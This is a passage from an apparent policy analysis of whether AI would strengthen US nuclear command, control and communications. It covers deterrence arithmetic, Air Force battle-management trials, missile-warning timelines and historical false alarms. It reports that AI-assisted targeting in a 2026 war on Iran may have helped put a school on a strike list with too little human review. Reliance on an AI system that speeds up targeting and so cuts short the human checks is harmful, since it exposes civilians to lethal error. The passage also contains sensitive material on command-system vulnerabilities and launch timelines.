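The adversary's q depends on how likely it thinks the American command system is to deliver a response and how likely it thinks the President is to order one. Suppose that, for a limited strike, it puts these chances at 95% and 20%. Multiplying them gives a q of 19%, below the 25% threshold. Raising the system's perceived reliability to 99% would increase q only to 19.8%. If better options instead raised the perceived chance of a presidential order to 30%, q would be 28.5%, enough to deter the strike.

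If an adversary already expects NC3 to work, the most useful AI would be the kind that drafts options. Such a tool would help only if a shortage of good options made the adversary doubt that the President would respond. The President might instead hesitate because the stakes seem too small, or because any nuclear response might lead to a larger war. A reliable model that forecast such a war could make the President less willing to respond, and an adversary might foresee that.

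The other promising case is an adversary that thinks it could paralyse the command system. This worried American planners in the Cold War. A historical paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) recounts that many war games began with Soviet strikes on Washington and nuclear bursts high above Nebraska, which would knock out power and telephone networks. Such an attack was meant to leave the United States with a "ragged" response. By the 1980s, communications had become the weak link, so buying more weapons did little for deterrence. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair likewise criticised strategists for comparing the two sides' forces while neglecting the system that would coordinate the response.

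In the model, a successful attack on communications lowers both q and C, but they have to fall a long way before deterrence fails. If C stays at 1,000, even a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. If the adversary expects a disorganized response and C falls to 100, the threshold rises to 9%, and a 5% chance no longer deters. American NC3 does not seem to have come close to that point, even when experts were most worried about it. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the system would still assure massive retaliation, though it might be less coherent.

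The quality of warning and command systems has become more important since the Cold War. Cimbala argues that the huge Cold War arsenals had so much redundancy that fairly simple systems were good enough. Arsenals are now much smaller, and cyberattacks are far more capable. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* adds that several nuclear states seem to have adopted doctrines that demand more of their command systems, so those systems can tolerate less damage. A limited response demands more because the President needs to know what has happened, choose a particular target, and probably keep control of the remaining forces afterwards.

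This qualifies the earlier result about limited strikes. The adversary might think that a damaged American system could still order a massive attack but would have only a 60% chance of managing a limited one. If there is a 30% chance that the President would want to respond, q is 18%. A more robust system that raised the 60% to 90% would bring q to 27%, just over the threshold. Making communications more resilient could therefore deter limited nuclear use, but only by an adversary that had seriously doubted them.

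This fits Hays's advice to put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. He wants a system that loses capacity gradually when parts of it fail, since a second strike depends more on assured control than on a fast reaction. Communications is also among the uses of AI that Hruby and Miller view most favourably. Better cyber defence would discourage attackers and reassure the country that owns the system. Automatic rerouting could reduce the pressure to escalate after an attack on communications, because the victim could repair the damage instead of treating it as the start of a nuclear strike.

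How much risk the United States should accept for these gains depends on how secure its deterrent already is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI. By that reasoning, a country with missile submarines at sea has little justification for accepting an unreliable tool to raise that confidence from 95% to 99%.

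### Denial, allies and early moves

Besides threatening retaliation, a state can deter by denial, which means persuading an adversary that its attack would fail to achieve its purpose. Hays connects NC3 with both. A command system that can guide missile defences, or that lets American forces keep operating after a strike, reduces what the attacker can hope to gain. In the limited case, cutting that gain, G, from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold from 25% to about 14%. An adversary that put the chance of retaliation at 15% would now hold back, even though it thought the President no more likely to retaliate than before.

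Deterrence by denial is attractive because it depends less on guesses about presidential resolve. AI might contribute to it by tracking missiles better. It might also help by stopping intrusions, since a rival that expects its hacking to fail has less reason to build a war plan around it. But a rival could see better tracking as a threat. Hruby and Miller point out that the United States would regard the ability to track hypersonic missiles as extra warning, while Russia would probably see it as part of a missile shield.

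Hays argues that visible and reliable control over nuclear forces reassures Japan, South Korea and NATO allies that American protection is real, and gives them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. An ally may want more certainty than it takes to deter an attacker, because the ally would suffer the damage if deterrence failed. An improvement might therefore be worth making to reassure allies even if it doesn't change an adversary's decision.

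Allies would never see the software itself, so they would have to judge it from joint exercises, consultations and the warnings that the United States shares with them. Hays thinks AI could combine allied data and supply faster, corroborated warning. He also thinks this could go wrong, for instance if allies' data conflict or an adversary tampers with a shared data stream. Faster assessment could also strain bodies such as NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which exist so that governments can deliberate together.

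The most practical way for better intelligence to strengthen deterrence may be to provide warning hours or days before a launch. In the Baltic crisis, analysts who noticed the first missile units leaving their bases would give the President time for diplomacy and the Air Force time to put bombers on alert or in the air. Bombers suit this purpose because the President can recall them, unlike missiles.

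Dispersal also solves part of the perception problem. Russia could see that the bombers had moved and that a surprise attack would now destroy fewer of them, without having to know that AI had found the missile units or believe any American claim about software. But the move could also look like preparation for an American attack, so the President would probably need to explain it. Hruby and Miller regard notice of launch preparations as stabilising in itself, but warn that a country with a small arsenal might respond to the surveillance behind it by building more weapons or planning to fire sooner.

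Better information could also show that no attack is coming. Hruby and Miller imagine panic spreading on social media while a system establishes that no massive attack is under way. This would reduce the pressure to use nuclear weapons. The benefit would be large, perhaps larger than any effect on an adversary's calculations, but it would come from preventing a war by correcting an American mistake rather than by deterring an enemy.

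### Do adversaries respond to the quality of NC3?

There is little public evidence on whether better intelligence processing would deter a rival. Cold War war games and spending show that American planners thought vulnerable command systems might invite an attack, but not that Soviet leaders agreed. Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) found that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty see value in AI for situational awareness, early threat detection and decision support. This finding is about what governments want for their own systems, so it is weak evidence of whether a rival's system would deter them.

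China's and Russia's anti-satellite weapons are slightly stronger evidence that the two countries see some point in disrupting American command, since they would otherwise have less reason to deploy the weapons. But many of the satellites that NC3 relies on also support conventional forces, so both countries might want these weapons even if they had no hope of preventing nuclear retaliation.

In 1992, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, who had been responsible for their control systems, told an American interviewer that the main fear had been a US first strike. According to notes by Mishulovich, the officer's main objective was therefore a system that could launch quickly. This is good evidence that beliefs about the other side can shape a command system, but it does not support the proponents' claim, because the officer was reacting to America's perceived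 ability to attack and responded by preparing to fire faster.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85% of industrial capacity. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. One anecdote can't establish how Brezhnev would have weighed a real decision, but it fits the full-scale case, in which deterrence depends almost entirely on C, the cost of war.

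CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two crisis games from 2023 that are the nearest thing to an experiment on this question. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years of national security experience, ran a fictional country, Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group was told how capable Purple State's AI was. In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' choices, but the group without the information talked more about diplomatic contact, partly because its members wanted to find out what Purple State's AI could do.

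This result is weak evidence against the idea that AI itself will change how leaders behave in a crisis. Lonergan (2025) is similarly sceptical in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, seeing a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. But with only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also varied what players knew about AI across a rival's whole national security system, not in nuclear command alone. Most importantly, CSIS had scripted Purple State to escalate in every round, so nothing Green State did could have deterred it. A closer test would put experienced players in charge of Purple State, tell half of them that Green State's nuclear command system had improved, and compare how many in each half attacked.

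## Would faster analysis give leaders more time?

AI would enlarge leaders' decision space only if it could speed up military analysis without making it worse, and if leaders used the saved time to think. No public test of either condition has involved nuclear command. The closest evidence comes from Air Force experiments in 2025 and the war with Iran in 2026.

### The Air Force's experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in Las Vegas. They tested whether AI could help battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

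In the July sprint, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a known target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work unaided, built tools within two weeks, and then compared crews with and without the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, matched human accuracy, and generated 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

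Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, whose team ran the sprints, was more guarded in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the algorithm's options would not have worked. For example, it might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy.

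Reviewing more options can also use up the time that the software saves. Generating 6,000 solutions to 20 problems gives an average of 300 per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for a single problem.

In the September sprint, human operators and AI tools had to produce whole courses of action, such as how to reroute aircraft after an attack on their base or protect a disabled Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the AI tools took under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

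Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained some of that gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. The operators also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, which they often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

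The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand, according to Henley. Weather was Claude's example of what the tools had missed in July, and the 97% score doesn't show that the companies had solved that problem.

STRATCOM's planners would probably do much better than 48%, since they are specialists working on familiar problems. But STRATCOM could also spend years preparing its data for the software, which would help the AI. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. If all the steps took equally long, doing one of them instantly would shorten the process by less than 8%.

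### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used AI on a far larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, finds the unit best placed to strike a target, and suggests a route and munitions. It replaced eight or nine separate systems. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Maven supported almost all the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

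Commanders have credited AI with large time savings. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, as saying AI helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The second example is closer to what supporters want for nuclear warning, because the crew got the same information earlier and could use the extra time to avoid the threat. Both figures are the commanders' own estimates, without a comparison group like the one in the DASH sprints.

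The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the United States had been compiling its target list for decades. Maven may have drawn many of its suggestions from that list, in which case much of the analysis was finished before the war began. The figure of 1,000 is therefore weaker evidence of fast analysis than it seems.

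One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170, most of them children. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war, and reports that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated target coding. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military's database still listed it as a military facility. According to The Decoder, an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note was lost between systems that did not exchange data.

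AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target list. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear but reported a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

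Later reports described a larger role for AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon investigation, which identified outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, shortened targeting timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also reports that investigators considered AI-assisted targeting a contributing cause. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not published its findings, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the investigators gave each failure.

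The out-of-date record seems to be the root cause in all of these accounts. If the September reports are right, the speed of the process then gave people less chance to catch the error. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review each one. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many reviewers work at once and Albergotti says they normally start a day or two before a strike.

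This matters for decision space because the military seems to have used much of the time that AI saved to hit more targets, when it could have used more of that time to check them.

### The thirty minutes of a missile attack

The United States decided when to strike Iran, but in a nuclear attack the enemy would choose the timing, and the United States would have to finish a launch under attack before the incoming missiles hit.

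A missile launched from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to Global Zero (2020), American satellites would detect its plume about a minute after launch and instantly send the data to NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon. Warning crews would then have to establish that the attack was real. They would normally want radar to confirm the satellite data, but radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. A timeline published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) shows how much of the half hour this assessment would take.

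Next, the STRATCOM commander would explain the options for retaliation at an emergency conference, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that the President would then have at most 10 minutes to decide. An NTI issue brief puts the limit at 12 minutes.

Sending and carrying out the order would use up the remaining time. The NTI brief allows two minutes to launch land-based missiles and 12 to launch missiles from submarines. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND (National Security Archive, 2019) estimated that land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision.

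These figures give a rough time budget. If detection takes one minute, the decision ten, and the launch and climb seven, 12 minutes are left for assessment and the conference. The table's split of those 12 minutes is assumed, and the time savings from AI are also guesses. In practice, some steps would overlap.

| Step | Minutes used | Minutes AI might save |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 0 |
| Assessment | 7 | 2 |
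| Conference and briefing | 5 | 1 |
| President's decision | 10 | 0 |
| Sending the order, launch and climb | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 3 |

AI can't save time on detection, because satellites already detect a missile's plume almost as soon as it appears. It could speed up assessment by combining the sensor tracks and comparing them with past launches, although it would still have to wait for radar data. It could also prepare the briefing while people were joining the conference, but it couldn't shorten the time needed to wake the President. Routing software would save little time if the communications links were intact, but if an attack had damaged them, it might deliver an order that otherwise wouldn't arrive.

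On these assumptions, the President would have 13 minutes to decide instead of ten. The three extra minutes could be valuable, for instance to ask whether a second sensor had confirmed the attack. But even if software completed the assessment and the briefing instantly, the President would have only 22 minutes. The extra time would also help only if the faster assessment were at least as accurate as the slower one, including in ruling out false alarms.

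Submarine-launched missiles leave much less time, because one fired from near the American coast might hit its target in 15 minutes or less. With the same allowances as before, detection, assessment, the conference and the launch would take 20 minutes. That is five minutes too long even if the President decided instantly, so saving three minutes with AI would not be enough. With NTI's two minutes for a launch instead of RAND's seven, those steps would take 15 minutes, and AI would give the President three minutes to decide instead of none.

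AI would make the greatest proportional difference in this case, but three minutes is still very little time to decide on nuclear war. If the President missed the deadline, the US might lose its land-based missiles but not its submarines at sea. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine attacks on the missile sites.

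### From hours to minutes

Cotton's own example of speed is giving the President new options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. TWZ reports that when he gave this example at CSIS, he said he was talking about planning and "not decision making", so it does not describe the warning window.

Two hours is four times the flight time of a Russian missile, so a President who wanted to launch under attack would currently have to pick a prepared plan rather than wait for a new one. A tool that produced a plan in two minutes could, in principle, add an option during the attack. But waiting for it would take up a fifth of a ten-minute decision, and hardly anyone would have time to check the result.

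The tool would be much more useful in a slower crisis. Suppose Russia has used one nuclear weapon against an American fleet, and the President wants to choose a response within 12 hours. If STRATCOM takes two hours to prepare each set of options and the President's advisers discuss each set for an hour, they can get through four rounds. If STRATCOM needed only two minutes for each set, they could get through 11. Alternatively, keeping to four rounds would save nearly eight hours, compared with the three minutes saved in the warning window. The advisers could use those hours to consult allies, question the intelligence and contact Moscow.

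The DASH results make such a saving plausible, but they don't establish it. Cotton's two hours presumably cover not just drafting but also checking which weapons are available and estimating the consequences of using them. If drafting takes half that time, software that drafted instantly would still leave an hour of work, and the advisers would get six rounds instead of four. That would still save far more time than AI could save after a missile launch.

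The argument that AI would give leaders more time is strongest for the period before a nuclear attack or after a limited one. Supporters weaken it when they use the few minutes a President would have under attack as their example of why speed matters, because software can save the least time then.

### Would leaders keep the saved time?

The main objection is that military organisations rarely leave saved time unused. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that AI compresses decision timelines and shifts the advantage to whoever can act coherently "at computational speed". Annett is writing about military AI in general and does not oppose the technology, but wants the Pentagon to adapt to this competition.

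Suppose the President has eight hours before a rival's next move. Staff work takes two, which leaves six for deliberation. AI then reduces the staff work to almost nothing, but the rival has bought similar software and can now move in five hours. The President therefore has about an hour less to deliberate than before.

Expectations inside the government could have the same effect even if the rival changes nothing. When a plan takes two hours to prepare, nobody blames the President for waiting that long. Once STRATCOM can deliver options in two minutes, a long discussion may look like hesitation, and advisers who want to act will have a finished plan to point to. The campaign in Iran somewhat supports this worry. Cooper praised AI for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and Feldstein thinks the campaign's leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

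The military's vocabulary adds to the problem. A commander can gain "decision advantage" over an opponent by acting sooner, but this uses up the time "decision space" is supposed to provide. The officers tend to use the two phrases together, as if more of one always meant more of the other.

The objection is weaker for the warning window, because a rival's AI cannot make missiles fly faster. A rival could still shorten the 30 minutes after launch by placing submarines closer to the coast. The race would mostly affect the hours and days before a launch, which is also when AI could save the most time.

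Supporters can reply that a government could reserve time for deliberation in its doctrine. STRATCOM could require a second team to check every AI-drafted option before it reached the President. It could also hold a crisis meeting at the planned time even if the options were ready early, unless an attack was under way. Annett favours writing such limits into the software and command procedures, and keeping a human in the loop for decisions that commit a country to a course of action.

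Such rules would bind the staff more firmly than the President, who could ignore them. They would still help, because the pace at which advisers present options influences how quickly a President feels obliged to choose. But reserving time isn't enough if people don't use it well. The normal review before a strike gave officers a day or two to examine targets like the one in Minab. Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the target was military unless they compared old and new images. A doctrine for nuclear planning would therefore have to specify what reviewers should check and give them an independent source to check it against.

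### Deciding after the warheads arrive

A government can also gain time by removing the deadline. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, Congress ordered a study of ways to give the President longer to decide on nuclear use. Chambers, Warden and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out the study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

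The idea of giving leaders more time is much older than the debate about AI. A Carter administration critique of launch under attack, in the National Security Archive's collection, accepted that a President could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but said that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), called "decide under attack", would let the President order a delayed response. The proposal warns that time pressure might otherwise lead the President to retaliate against a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack.

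If the United States stopped relying on launch under attack, the President would no longer have to decide before the warheads landed. Submarines could retaliate hours or more later, after officials had established who had attacked and what had survived. Better assessment software could not provide that much time, because even instant analysis would leave only 22 minutes in the time budget above. The change would also give the President more time in an attack by submarine-launched missiles, where AI helps very little.

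But waiting would expose the land-based missiles, the command links and even the President to the attack. A President who doubted that an order could get through later would still feel pressure to give it immediately.

Partial integration could reduce that pressure. AI that defended the command network, or found a working communications route after the first explosions, would make it safer to wait. It might therefore give the President more time than AI that shortened the assessment by two minutes, provided the United States changed its plans accordingly.

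## Would AI make attack warning more reliable?

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. More sensitive sensors miss fewer attacks but usually raise more false alarms. After investigating a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this balance "a continuing problem" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. AI would make warning more reliable if it reduced one kind of error without increasing the other.

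AI could well make attack warning more reliable. A simple threshold has to ignore weak signals, because accepting them would also let in fires, sunlight and noise. A trained model can combine weak clues, such as a signal's brightness, movement and duration, and might detect a dim missile that no single clue would reveal. This could also help it reject false tracks. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify likely missiles. Agahi also suggests using AI to spot unusual sensor readings that point to broken equipment, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

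But a more sensitive system also gives people more to assess. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that rule-based AI already fuses data for early warning. To make warning more reliable, a learned model has to do better than these existing systems.

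### How sensors check one another

The main protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which works because infrared satellites and radars tend to produce different errors. Reflected sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused a warning radar in Greenland to signal a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon would not have looked like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite.

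The check depends on keeping the two sources separate until they reach the people who compare them. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's conclusions about a submarine attack with data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. Radar data on land-based missiles reached the other posts only through NORAD.

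Officers got plenty of practice at assessing warning data. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the next level, which includes the President.

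Those four alarms suggest how far improved data processing might help. In October 1979 a radar mistook an old rocket body, about to fall from orbit, for a missile launch. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked unusual. The sensors had detected real objects in both cases, so a better classifier might have resolved the alarms sooner. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from NORAD's own computers, while the sensors had detected nothing.

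### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to another National Security Archive posting. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. The usual explanation, given in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. It says that software for simulating an attack had somehow moved into the live display, and that NORAD could never reproduce the failure.

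Officers discovered the mistake by checking the sensors. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, radar sites reported no attack to the warning centre, and after six minutes the satellite data had not confirmed one either. Some people had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated data for a real attack. A realistic exercise contains the same readings as a real attack, so somebody has to look outside the data to tell them apart. Lin seems to be right about any model that received only the simulated data. A model with its own connection to the radars could have noticed the mismatch, but officers discovered it by asking the radar sites. The remedy was to move testing to a separate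 facility, which GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in 1981 should prevent a repeat.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is a better case for improved processing. At about 2:25 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. NORAD told SAC it had no sign of a launch, but SAC still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already hit. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s in a message that NORAD sent constantly to test its communications lines.

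Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. But the alert continued, and the last conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, according to Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Three days later the error returned, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that software installed to catch a repeat had not immediately identified it, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

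A program without machine learning could have exposed this error in seconds by comparing NORAD's messages with the sensor data. NORAD fixed the problem with ordinary error-checking, a new test message that contained no missile counts, and a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to the other posts. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer also had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers.

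Podvig is more worried that officers gave so much weight to random numbers on a screen when their own sensors contradicted them. An assessment from a sophisticated AI system might have been harder to dismiss, and a call to NORAD would have helped little if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its conclusion. The nonsensical numbers were also a clue that the warning was false, and a model that turned the same corrupted input into a coherent picture of an attack would have removed that clue.

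In the Soviet case, the sensors were wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, satellites reported a handful of American missile launches to a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a period of high tension over new missiles in Europe. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Ground radar, which would have picked up incoming missiles minutes later, showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

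Of the three cases, machine learning could have helped most in this one, because a model trained on many examples of sunlit cloud might have rejected these signals. But the system was less than a year old and would have had few examples to train on. Petrov doubted the warning partly because of what he knew about the system. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as an engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its software, which had entered service before it was fully ready. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (2026) contrasts the untested system he distrusted with a modern AI tool. An officer who had watched such a tool perform well for years would have less reason to doubt it when it failed.

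In all three cases, the false alarm was caught mainly because people doubted it, but they needed something to check it against. In 1979 and 1980 they had sensor data that contradicted the screens. Petrov had a clear idea of what an American attack should look like, and radar had detected no missiles.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Sensors have to be extraordinarily good before an alarm about a very rare event is likely to be true. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If *p* is the daily chance of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the daily false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm means an attack is:

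*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The chance that an alarm is real is about 1%. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of about 10,100 alarms would be real.

If a second sensor were equally good and made its mistakes independently, the system could raise the alarm only when both detected an attack on the same day. It would then raise the alarm for 98 of the 100 attacks. Each sensor would still give 10,000 false alarms, but both would do so on the same day only about once in the whole period. An alarm would now be right about 99% of the time, but the system would miss one more attack in a hundred than one sensor alone would.

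Suppose the military then runs both sensors' data through one AI layer, which makes both seem to falsely report an attack once in 100,000 days, or about once in 274 years. Even this low rate adds 1,000 false alarms over the 100 million days, and the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 9%.

| Arrangement | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
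| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors behind one AI layer | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |
| Two sensors, each with its own AI layer | 98 | 1 | 99% |

In the last row, the AI fails as often as in the row above, once in 100,000 days for each layer. If the layers fail independently, both will almost never fail together, so the AI does practically no harm. Any improvement it made to each sensor's detection would then be a real gain.

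NORAD's computers produced three false attack alerts in seven months, a far worse record than that of the AI layer in the example. These alerts did less damage than the third row implies because officers could look at sensor data that had bypassed those computers. If a single AI layer were the only route from the sensors to the officers, the officers would lose that check.

Nobody knows the daily chance of attack, and it changes with events. If it rose to one in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor would be right about 91% of the time, with no change in the equipment. Officers would be right to take such an alarm more seriously, but they would also be more likely to believe a false alarm caused by a broken chip. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided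 with serious tensions or Soviet missile tests. Agahi notes that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat. The software may improve *d* and *f*, but people still have to supply *p*.

### Where to put the AI

These numbers are a reason to use AI separately within each sensor's chain. One model could clean up the satellite data, and another, built separately, could help distinguish missiles from debris in the radar data. Officers would still see each result on its own, along with the data behind it. The single merged picture that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would be riskier if the formal warning process came to depend on it. Outside that process, it could still help analysts understand what an adversary's forces were doing, for instance.

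The Federation of American Scientists workshop placed early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least where rule-based AI combines the data. Participants worried more about generative AI, which produces text or images. Generative models bring extra problems, but where a tool sits in the system may matter more than its type. The component that failed in 1980 was a simple chip, and it caused so much trouble because several command posts relied on the messages that passed through it.

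Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who manage the response. A shared AI system could undo this separation unnoticed. If one model assessed the warning and also drafted the President's options, the President could receive a mistaken assessment along with a plan that seemed to fit it.

### What could a model learn about an attack?

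Machine-learning systems need large amounts of accurate data, and there is none from a nuclear war between major powers. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, warns that AI could therefore fail in a real situation. This objection is stronger for some uses than for others. Countries regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, so a model can learn from real examples what a launch looks like. The thousands of harmless events that warning crews examine could help it distinguish launches from other things. But it would have no real examples of a large attack, with hundreds of missiles, jammed radars and perhaps damaged satellites.

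To train an AI model for attack warning, developers would have to rely mainly on simulations, which contain their designers' guesses about how the enemy would attack and how American equipment would respond. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. A model trained this way might perform very well in tests that share the simulator's assumptions and then fail in an attack that doesn't match them.

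Lin's objections apply even if the data are good. Machine learning finds statistical patterns, which don't show what caused the readings. A trained model also has no readable rules, so an officer may be unable to find out why it raised an alarm. Lin also thinks AI is no better than humans at dealing with "unknown unknowns". A model has only its data and the framework it was given, while people can sometimes guess that something strange is going on. In June 1980, officers could dismiss what their screens showed without knowing about the faulty chip.

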